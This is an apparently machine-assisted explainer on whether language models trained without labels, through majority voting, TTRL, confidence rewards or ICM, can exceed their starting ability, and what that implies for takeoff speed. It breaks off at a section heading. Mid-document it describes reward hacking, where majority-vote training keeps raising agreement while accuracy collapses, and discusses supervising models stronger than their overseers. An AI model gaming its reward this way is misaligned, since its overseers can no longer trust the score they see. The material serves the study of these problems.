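# Can AI systems that improve themselves without labels pass their starting ability, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

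## The question, and four meanings of "initial capability"

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Everything they do afterwards to make it follow instructions or reason through problems is called post-training. Most post-training relies on labels, which are correct answers or human judgements from outside the model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) notes that good labels are expensive, and that people may have little useful to add once a model nears their own level.

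Label-free training is post-training in which the training signal comes from the model itself or from an automatic check, instead of from labels. It often raises test scores, but it is unclear how far the gains can go. They may stop at what the base model could already do, in some sense of "could", or they may go beyond it. The answer matters for takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A system that could keep raising its own ability without help might make that transition quickly.

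### Training a model on its own answers

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each output is. In fine-tuning, developers show the model inputs paired with the outputs they want and adjust the weights to make those outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for mathematics, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 if it is not. Someone has to know the right answer, so this method still uses labels. For computer code, automatic tests can give the reward instead. An outside checker is a procedure like this, which is independent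 of the model and can tell right from wrong.

In a closed loop, a model has no labels or outside checker, so it alone judges its outputs. It can still get a substitute for a label by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. The attempts vary because a language model draws each answer at random from its probabilities. Right attempts agree, while wrong ones tend to differ from one another, so the most common answer is right more often than any single attempt.

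Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, built a training method on that observation. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, a few worked examples written by people and a set of questions without answers. The model wrote 32 step-by-step solutions to each question, and the method kept those that reached the most common answer, without checking whether that answer was correct. One question concerns a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Of three solutions printed in the paper, two reach $108 and one, which omits the appetizer, reaches $96. The majority answer is $108, so the method discards the $96 solution. Huang and colleagues then rewrote each remaining solution in four formats, some with the reasoning and some with only the answer, and fine-tuned the model on all of them.

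The method depends on agreement among solutions being a fair guide to correctness. It was on the training questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, where the winning answer was correct more often when a larger share of solutions supported it. Wrong answers that won usually had fewer solutions behind them, so they added fewer bad solutions to the training set. After training, the accuracy of a single step-by-step answer on GSM8K's test questions rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. Scores also rose on six other benchmarks whose questions the model had not trained on, though some gains were modest (35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA, a set of algebra problems). When the team gave the model only ten real questions and had it write the rest itself, GSM8K accuracy still reached 66.2%.

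Later work still uses the majority vote of Huang and colleagues. *Better, Faster* (2026) presents a newer method for training reasoning models, which normally uses correct answers. When the majority vote replaced them, the average gain was 6.14%, slightly less than with correct answers. Other researchers have since made the vote itself the reward in reinforcement learning.

### What a model might pass

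Whether PaLM gained a new ability depends on how we define its initial capability, and there are at least four possible definitions. An invented question helps to distinguish them. How many whole numbers from 1 to 300 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? There are 150 multiples of 2 and 60 multiples of 5, but 30 numbers are multiples of both, so 180 are excluded and the answer is 120. A careless solver subtracts those 30 twice and gets 90.

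Suppose a base model outputs 120 in 40% of its samples and 90 in 20%, with the rest spread thinly over other numbers. Developers train it on its own most common answer, and afterwards it outputs 120 in 95% of samples.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Has the model passed its start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one answer is right (pass@1) | 40% | 95% | Yes |
| Winner of a vote over 100 samples | 120, almost always | 120 | No |
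| Chance of at least one right answer in 100 samples (pass@100) | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | No |
| Is the right answer out of reach of affordable sampling? | No | No | No, it was always within reach |

This is a large improvement on pass@1, and a user who asks once will notice it, but the other measures do not change. Training has moved probability onto an answer the model already favoured, which is called sharpening. One might also call it elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that a model has but does not reliably show.

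Passing the starting vote is harder, because the model must correctly answer a question that the vote got wrong. Suppose the base model instead answers 90 in half its samples and 120, the correct answer, in only 30%. The majority answer is now 90, and training on it makes the correct answer rarer than before. Training on this question alone therefore can't take the model past its own vote. But a model trains on thousands of questions at once, so it may learn to add back the overlap from problems where the majority was right, and then do the same on this one. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens.

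The general form of the table's third row is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Yue and colleagues use it to probe the limits of what a model can solve. They say explicitly that it does not measure practical usefulness, because a user who gets a thousand answers still has to find the good one. Majority voting picks one answer, so it can miss a correct solution that appears only once or twice. In mathematics, pass@k can also count lucky hits, because bad reasoning sometimes produces the right number, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. Yue and colleagues checked some of the successful solutions by hand to guard against this.

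*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a usable test for passing the base model on this measure. The trained model must solve problems that the base model failed to solve, with both given the same large number of samples. Totals alone can mislead, since the trained model may solve some new problems but fail others that the base model solved. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts separately the questions that both models solve, those that only the trained model solves, and those that only the base model solves.

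Still, a base model that fails in k samples might have succeeded in more. If each independent sample has a chance s of being right, the chance of seeing at least one right answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose the base model gives the right answer, 120, once in 5,000 samples on average. The chance of seeing it is 5% with 256 samples and 81% with 8,192, the number Wu and colleagues use for some mathematics tests. An experimenter who stopped at 256 would probably credit the trained model with a new ability, even though the base model already had it at a low rate.

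The last row of the table therefore covers whether a feasible amount of sampling would have reached the answer. The limit to feasible amounts is needed because a language model ordinarily gives every finite string of text some probability above zero, so in principle it could produce any answer. Yue and colleagues remark that even picking fragments of text at random would eventually produce a correct solution. But if the chance per sample is one in a billion, a model needs nearly 700 million samples to have an even chance of producing the answer at least once, so for practical purposes it cannot solve the problem.

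This is the strongest of the four senses and the hardest to test. If 8,192 samples all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per sample is below about one in 2,700, which is far from showing that it is as low as one in a billion. But there is reason to expect trouble here. As the paper on curriculum reinforcement learning points out, a problem on which no sampled answer is correct gives the reward nothing to reinforce. A model therefore gets no signal from the problems it would have the most to learn from.

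By these standards, Huang and colleagues' result is better than simple sharpening would suggest. Before training, PaLM scored 74.4% on GSM8K by voting over 32 samples. After training, its single answers scored 73.5%, almost matching the old vote, and they beat the old vote on three of the six benchmarks in the main experiment. The trained model's vote beat the old vote on all six, by 1.1 to 7.7 percentage points, and reached 82.1% on GSM8K.

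So the model did pass its starting vote, at least on average and in a single round. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since Huang and colleagues drew the later samples with a higher randomness setting, chosen because it gave the best scores on two of the benchmarks. They suggest that the model needed the extra randomness because training had narrowed the spread of its outputs, as one would expect from sharpening. Their main results cover only single answers and votes, not pass@k, so they don't show whether the trained PaLM could solve any problem whose correct answer had never appeared in its samples.

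### Two things called self-improvement

Readers on an AI safety forum discussed the paper within about a week of its release. One found no second round of training and wondered whether the reported gain was the result of one pass or the most that any number of passes could give. The same reader did not mind that self-written questions had brought a smaller gain, since a process that needs no supervision could be run again. Readers were also puzzled that the method worked at all. One guessed that a model with inconsistent beliefs improves when they are made consistent, even without new information. Another raised the example of physics cranks, who also teach themselves but can't tell their good attempts from their bad ones and so grow more confident in their errors.

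One commenter found the name "self-improvement" reasonable but pointed out that in earlier discussions of AI risk it had meant an AI redesigning itself, and that fine-tuning on majority answers is only loosely related to that. The older idea goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. Good argued that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

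Good describes recursive self-improvement, in which each gain raises the capacity to make further gains. Self-training, which updates a model's weights on its own outputs, has this property only weakly, if at all, in that a model with better votes produces better training material for the next round. The model's design does not change, and in the PaLM experiment people chose the method and decided when to stop. Good's machine does the designers' work. Its present-day counterpart is the research loop, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. That work includes running experiments and collecting new data, so it can add information that no model had at the start.

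The literature uses one word for both. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sort 1,250 recent papers and complain that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" hide very different ambitions. They put 340 of the papers under training on self-generated data, rewards or teaching signals, and 139 under automated research, where they observe that improvement compounds across successive systems rather than within one. Yang and colleagues allow a self-improving system to use outside checkers and even other models as teachers. They require only that the process run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the last. By that definition, a single round of majority voting hardly qualifies, but a program that improves by playing a game thousands of times does, even though it learns who won from the rules of the game.

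The distinction matters because of an inference that people are tempted to draw from results on self-training. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Label-free self-training cannot take a model past its initial capability.
2. A fast takeoff would have to come from self-training of that kind.
3. Therefore takeoff will be gradual.

Chen and colleagues describe a sceptical position that relies on something like the first step, as well as on limits on computing power and the weakness of current systems at choosing research problems. They also say that none of the results behind this position limits what bounded self-improvement could achieve with people directing it.

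The first step is unclear until we specify which capability is the initial one. A ceiling at the starting model's majority vote would be low. A ceiling at pass@k, with k in the thousands, would leave much room for improvement. A model that solved on its first attempt every problem it now solves once in a thousand attempts would be a far better research assistant, even if it solved no new problems. The second step is more doubtful, because Good's argument doesn't require the machine to learn only from its own answers, and it could also run experiments.

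## Training on majority votes: early gains and later collapse

Huang and colleagues took the majority vote of PaLM's answers only once, before training, and the trained model scored a little above its starting majority vote. Repeating the vote after every update would turn this into a loop, the simplest candidate for label-free improvement that builds on itself.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

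Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built such a loop. They named it test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions of the test itself, without seeing the answers. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program reads off the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Every solution that reaches this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
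4. A reinforcement learning update, computed from 32 of the 64 solutions to save time, makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Each time a question is repeated, a new majority vote is taken among the updated model's answers. Training ran for 80 such rounds on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard questions from an American school mathematics competition.

The accuracy of single answers rose steeply on mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model with 7 billion weights. It went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, an easier competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%. Other models gained less. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. Training the Qwen model on one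 benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it had done more than memorise its own answers to one test.

Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models surpass the majority vote of the model they started from. They had expected that vote to be the upper limit, since it supplied the rewards. They attribute the result to the votes improving during training. As a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on AMC, the accuracy of its single answers and of its 16-sample vote rose together, so later updates used more accurate votes than early ones did.

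They add that rewards can be more accurate than the votes behind them. Suppose the vote on a hard question picks a wrong answer that has 10% of the samples, while the right answer has 5%. Those 15% of samples get the wrong reward, but the other 85% are also wrong answers and correctly get zero. This accuracy helps less than it seems to, because the only answer that earns a positive reward is still wrong.

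The paper concludes that the method enables "unbounded lifelong learning". But its claim about the starting vote does not hold for every model. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, ran TTRL on a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with 83 AMC questions. The accuracy of single answers rose from 66.0% to 70.3%, but the model had reached 83.1% before TTRL by voting over 32 samples.

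### Why rewarding agreement sharpens a model

A team that overlaps with the first one, and includes Zuo, later asked how long the gains last. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, begin with the mathematics of a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for changing the model too much. Let π be the model's present distribution over solutions y, q the new distribution, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

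Σ q(y)·r(y) − β · Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/π(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals π and grows as the two differ more. β sets the weight of this penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives q(y) proportional to π(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

With a majority-vote reward, r(y) is 1 for solutions that reach the winning answer and 0 for the rest. The step therefore multiplies the probability of every winning solution by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales everything to add up to 1. If the winning answer had total probability p before the step, it now has

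p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Equivalently, the step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose β = 1, a wrong answer leads with 40%, the right answer has 30%, and the remaining 30% is spread over many other answers.

| Full steps | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
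| 2 | 83.1% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Real updates move only part of the way towards p′. He et al. write the result as p + η(p′ − p), where η lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, the first update takes the wrong answer from 40% to 42.4% instead of 64.4%. The wrong answer still becomes more likely, but it takes more updates to reach the same level.

Their Theorem 1 shows that p converges to 1, and the shortfall 1 − p shrinks geometrically, if the winning answer never changes and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from p to p′. The final model gives only solutions that reach the initial winning answer, in the same proportions to one another as before. If every update goes all the way to p′, the shortfall is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each time, which is about 0.37 when β is 1. One inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but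 the conclusion still holds because p never falls below its starting value, so each update removes at least a fixed share of the shortfall.

The result depends on measuring the KL penalty from the model as it stands before each step. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, training on the same reward would settle at its optimum, the first row after the start, with the wrong answer at 64.4%. The default experiments used no KL penalty, so β is part of the theory and doesn't correspond to any setting in those runs.

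A direct check agreed with the theorem. The team trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples in each vote. All four winning answers kept their lead, rising from 7–15% of the probability to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

### Five rewards that rise and then fall

Majority voting is one of several ways to reward a model for its own confidence. Others use the probabilities that the model gives to fragments of text. Some of these use entropy, which is low when a few options have most of the probability. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each of five such rewards, after tuning the settings separately for each.

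| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | A final answer that most samples share | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-fragment probabilities that are far from equal | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low entropy at each fragment, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Fragments with a high average log-probability | Repetitive text |
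| Probability | A high probability for the whole output | Very short answers |

Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole output favors short answers, because that probability is a product of numbers below 1 and each extra fragment lowers it. If the reward is an average over fragments instead, the model can raise it by padding its solution with text that is easy to predict. A vote on final answers does not directly reward either brevity or padding.

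Training on each of the five rewards raised accuracy on competition problems at first and lowered it later. For a while, majority-vote training matched or beat training with correct answers on three benchmarks. Later, the model's samples continued to agree more often while their accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. It makes it hard to know when to stop training, because the only score visible without labels keeps improving.

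Better tuning delayed the collapse. The team varied the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness), the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question, and performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse reflects a basic limit rather than a tuning problem.

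That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The main experiments use a very small model by current standards, and the largest model in the comparison of training histories has 8 billion weights. One of the four models in that comparison did not collapse during its run, and more than 80% of its rewards stayed correct throughout. It was a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The general theory is also incomplete, because He and colleagues only sketch a proof for the other rewards, and the sketch doesn't cover self-certainty. These results make indefinite improvement from confidence alone look unlikely, but they don't establish a limit for large models.

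The timing of collapse varied widely between models. For seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the researchers recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, this took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, probably because both depend on how often the base model is confident and right. The researchers suggest using the collapse step to choose a base model, since measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. They also say this needs no labels, which seems inconsistent with their definition of collapse, since checking the rewards requires the correct answers. Seven models are also a small sample for a general rule.

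### What one question does to another

To study training on single problems, the team picked 25 at random from MATH-500 and trained the model on each one separately for 100 passes, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Training changed whether the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next fragment of text, was correct in only 3 of the 25 cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, it made the model more confident in what it already said. This is close to what a theory of sharpening predicts.

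Under Theorem 1, accuracy should rise and then level off, not collapse. The model should end up giving its original majority answer to every training question, so its accuracy would equal that of its starting vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of its single answers. For accuracy to fall to nearly zero, questions whose majority answer was correct must come to have a wrong one, which the theorem's first assumption rules out.

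The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B both collapsed before seeing any question twice. One pass through the 17,000 problems takes about 266 steps at the default batch size of 64, but Qwen's rewards were almost all wrong by step 200 and Llama's by step 40. Training on earlier questions must therefore have damaged the answers to later ones, through the weights that all questions share. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this effect because it treats each question separately.

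To isolate the effect, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they took votes on 1,024 problems once, at the start, and trained the model on those fixed answers for 1,024 updates. The model's agreement with the votes reached 100%, as the formula predicts, while its accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. Each run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, but the number of different problems ranged from 32 to 16,384. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed, and those with 512 always did. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. So repeated sharpening on the same few problems is fairly harmless,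 and the collapse comes from training on many different ones.

He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems with local changes to its weights, while a large set forces changes that affect everything. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, a small gap given how different the outcomes were. A simpler explanation may be that the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for its question, so a question produces no further update once all its samples agree. When a model trains on 32 problems, its samples soon agree on all of them and it nearly stops changing. With thousands of problems, its samples always still disagree on some, so it keeps changing.

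Either explanation would account for the success of TTRL, whose benchmarks contain between 30 and 500 questions. When the team trained on 40 competition questions, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those questions and on AIME 2024. Using votes to adapt to a short test seems fairly safe, but a process that is stable only on small problem sets is a poor model for open-ended improvement. Gkountouras and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern with 339 problems. TTRL raised their 4-billion-weight model's accuracy from 32.5% to 41.4% on AIME 2024 questions outside the training set. Accuracy then fell to 39.4%, and knowing to stop at the peak would have required the correct answers.

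Training on one question can also improve a model's answers to others. He et al. trained a model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. Each time, the model began solving two other problems that it had been getting wrong. But these two test problems were ones the model had also learned to solve when trained on them directly, so it was already close to solving them.

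A larger test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong at the start and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved without a collapse. The model can't have learned the right answers to the training problems, because it was never rewarded for them for long. It may have learned to write answers in the expected format, which is how earlier work cited in the paper explains the early gains from such rewards. Sharpening may also have helped on test questions where the model's majority answer was already right. As Gkountouras and colleagues note, reinforcement learning can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models even with random rewards. A gain on new questions therefore shows that the effects of training carry over to them, but not whether the model learned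 anything it couldn't already do.

### When a wrong majority becomes permanent

Average scores can hide losses on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through TTRL training in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In their main breakdown, 44.5% of problems were solvable before training and stayed so, and the method mostly made the model more consistent on them. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were solvable at the start and lost accuracy.

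The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy on 53.8% of problems and learned 0.2%. Qwen3-4B, which already answered most problems reliably at the start, lost accuracy on 0.8% and learned 0.4%. Llama's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because greater consistency on other problems outweighed the losses. If the per-problem figures and the overall scores come from comparable runs, Llama also sometimes solved problems on which it had lost accuracy, since the other 46.2% of problems could contribute at most 46.2 points to its final score.

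On the MATH-500 problems that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period the extinction window, and problems rarely recovered after it closed. The flip rate, which is how often the winning answer changes from one step to the next, can serve as a warning sign without labels. It falls as the vote settles, before accuracy visibly drops, but it can't show whether the vote is settling on a right or wrong answer.

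The team used the flip rate to design a more cautious training method, TTRL-Guard. It reduces rewards on unstable questions, gives a small reward to popular minority answers, and skips some updates on questions that were once contested and now look settled. Compared with plain TTRL on the Llama model, it cut the share of problems that lost accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised the average score over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. In Gkountouras and colleagues' comparison on a different model, TTRL-Guard scored 70.5% on AMC and plain TTRL scored 70.3%, so the benefit may be largest for weaker models, which plain TTRL can harm more.

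Taking more samples per vote helps only when the model's most common answer is right. In the worked example, the model initially gives the wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. If it takes 8 samples and breaks ties at random, the right answer wins the first vote about 37% of the time. With 64 samples it wins about 17% of the time, and with 1,024 almost never. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for questions with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, then a vote over m samples is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). If each is right with probability at most 1/2 − γ, the vote is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). Extra samples reduce the random error in a vote but don't correct a bias toward the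 wrong answer, and a confident wrong majority generally can't be distinguished from a confident right one without outside information.

These odds also bear on Theorem 1, whose check used 1,024 samples per vote. The default training runs used 8, so the answer that leads at the start need not win every vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how often it loses in the end. They study questions with a fixed list of short answers and measure the leader's advantage as g = log(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the starting probabilities of the two most likely answers. In the simplest case, where an update to one answer does not disturb the others, the runner-up eventually takes over with probability close to

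1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)).

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, η is now the size of a training step, and σ is a constant the team computes from the randomness of the votes. The formula becomes exact as the steps become small. In their illustration, with ten options, 8 samples per vote and a step of 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Smaller steps favour the leader because more votes take place before either answer gains a large advantage, so random variation between votes averages out. Answers ranked below the runner-up almost never win.

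One answer usually takes the lead for good early in training, long before it is clearly ahead. The two answers are still close at that point, and each later update widens the gap. In the experiments that ran for 300 training steps, one answer reached 95% of the probability on 1,792 questions, and it never lost the lead afterward on any of them.

In a real network, answers share weights, so lowering the probability of an unpopular answer can also lower that of a leading one. This can make the runner-up win more often than the simple formula predicts. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate the competition between answers. Their simulations predicted the winning answer better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, even with up to 64 questions sharing the weights.

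So the assumption that the first majority always wins doesn't hold when the vote is close. A right answer in a close second place can overtake the leader, but a right answer with a narrow lead is just as likely to be overtaken. Chance alone therefore gives no reason to expect a net gain, and a consistent gain would still have to come from transfer between questions.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from Gkountouras and colleagues, who use the vote differently. Their method, CANON, takes one solution that reached the majority answer and shows it as a reference to a frozen copy of the model. At each point in each of the model's original solutions, the copy gives its probabilities for the next fragment of text. Training moves the model towards those probabilities, although the model never sees the reference solution. CANON therefore gives detailed guidance at every point, including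 in solutions that disagreed with the majority, whereas TTRL gives one number per solution.

After one training pass over the AMC questions, the accuracy of single answers rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.5%, and it also improved on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Training that only made the model more likely to give its existing majority answer to each question could not have improved the majority vote. But the vote gained only two correct answers out of 83 on AMC and one out of 30 on each AIME. Pass@32 rose more clearly on AIME 2025, from 14 to 19 of the 30 questions.

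Wrong majority votes did relatively little harm. Across 1,493 cases in three models, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where the most common answer was wrong and had at least half, which happened in only 41 cases. But a second round of training, on new solutions sampled from the improved model, added at most one point, and a third made the model worse.

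## Labelling by internal consistency on strong base models

Majority voting labels each question separately, so it can't use what a model has learned about how questions relate to each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that looks for agreement across a whole dataset. A base model labels thousands of statements as true or false, and a search adjusts the labels until the model can predict each one well from the others and they don't contradict each other. The model then trains on these labels. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

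### A weak teacher and a strong student

ICM grew out of earlier work on a problem that people may face with very capable models: how to supervise a system that is better at the task than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated the problem with two language models. A small model labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model trained on those labels. The team measured the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

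PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score after training on correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 78%, and the same student would score 90% with correct labels, PGR is 18/30, or 0.6.

In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4 family, students consistently beat their teachers. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language benchmarks. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. A student can also learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, a problem that motivated the theory in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024).

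The student's advantage over its teacher comes from its own pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves this for a simplified setting, where the weak labels draw out a feature the strong model already has. PGR builds in the same assumption, since a perfect score of 1 means only that the student does as well as it would have with correct labels. PGR also depends heavily on the training method. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week tuning four known methods on small Qwen models and reached 0.23, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents' gains disappeared on a production model.

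### Choosing labels that predict one another

ICM does without the teacher. It gives each possible labelling D of the dataset a score:

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j).

Here xᵢ is a statement and yᵢ is its label, true or false. The first sum is called mutual predictability. To compute it, a program takes each statement in turn, puts all the other labelled statements into the prompt, and reads off the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. The sum is high when a single concept explains all the labels. In the second sum, c(i, j) is 1 if the labels on statements i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. People write the rules for what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right. The weight α usually starts at 50.

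Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements, which run roughly as follows:

1. Lying is more harmless than being honest.
2. Being honest is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can statements 3 and 4. The team also requires one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible labellings. The table scores three of these and one that breaks the rule. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity every label in a row has the same probability given the other three labels.

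| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label | α × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labelling false, true, false, true fits the ordinary meaning of "harmless". Reversing every label is just as orderly, but it gives the word the opposite of its usual meaning, so the model assigns each label a lower probability. The mixed labelling marks both honesty and cheating as harmless, and no obvious concept covers both.

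Marking everything true gets the best score in this example, even after the penalty for two contradictions, each counted in both directions. A language model that has just read "true" three times tends to predict it again. Wen and colleagues similarly found in practice that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

Trying every labelling of 2,000 statements is impossible, so the search changes a few labels at a time:

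1. It gives random labels to about eight statements.
2. It picks another statement, or returns to one that already has a label.
3. The model gives that statement the label it finds most probable in light of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries each consistent pair of labels for the two statements and keeps the pair with the higher score.
5. If the total score has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen by an amount d, the change stays with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

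Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration and a 2% chance at the thousandth. This technique, simulated annealing, lets the search recover from a bad start. On one benchmark, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

### How close ICM came to correct labels

The main tests used base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. For GSM8K, the model judged whether a proposed solution was correct. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and for Alpaca the model judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. Each training set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

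| Task | Plain prompting | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the dataset's labels are the correct answers, yet the model scored only about one percentage point higher with them than with ICM's labels. This suggests that the base model could already do these tasks and only needed to learn which ability to use. When the team randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's, the model did substantially worse than with ICM's labels, so it wasn't simply ignoring label errors. On TruthfulQA, the smaller Llama did moderately worse with ICM labels than with correct ones, as one would expect if it had less ability to bring out.

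Alpaca's training data has one crowdworker's label for each pair of replies, and training on ICM's labels instead scored 2.5 points higher. The test answers are also human judgments, each decided by the majority of four people. So the model learned to predict a group's opinion better from its own labels than from one person's, but people still defined which answers were right.

### Passing the supervisor and passing oneself

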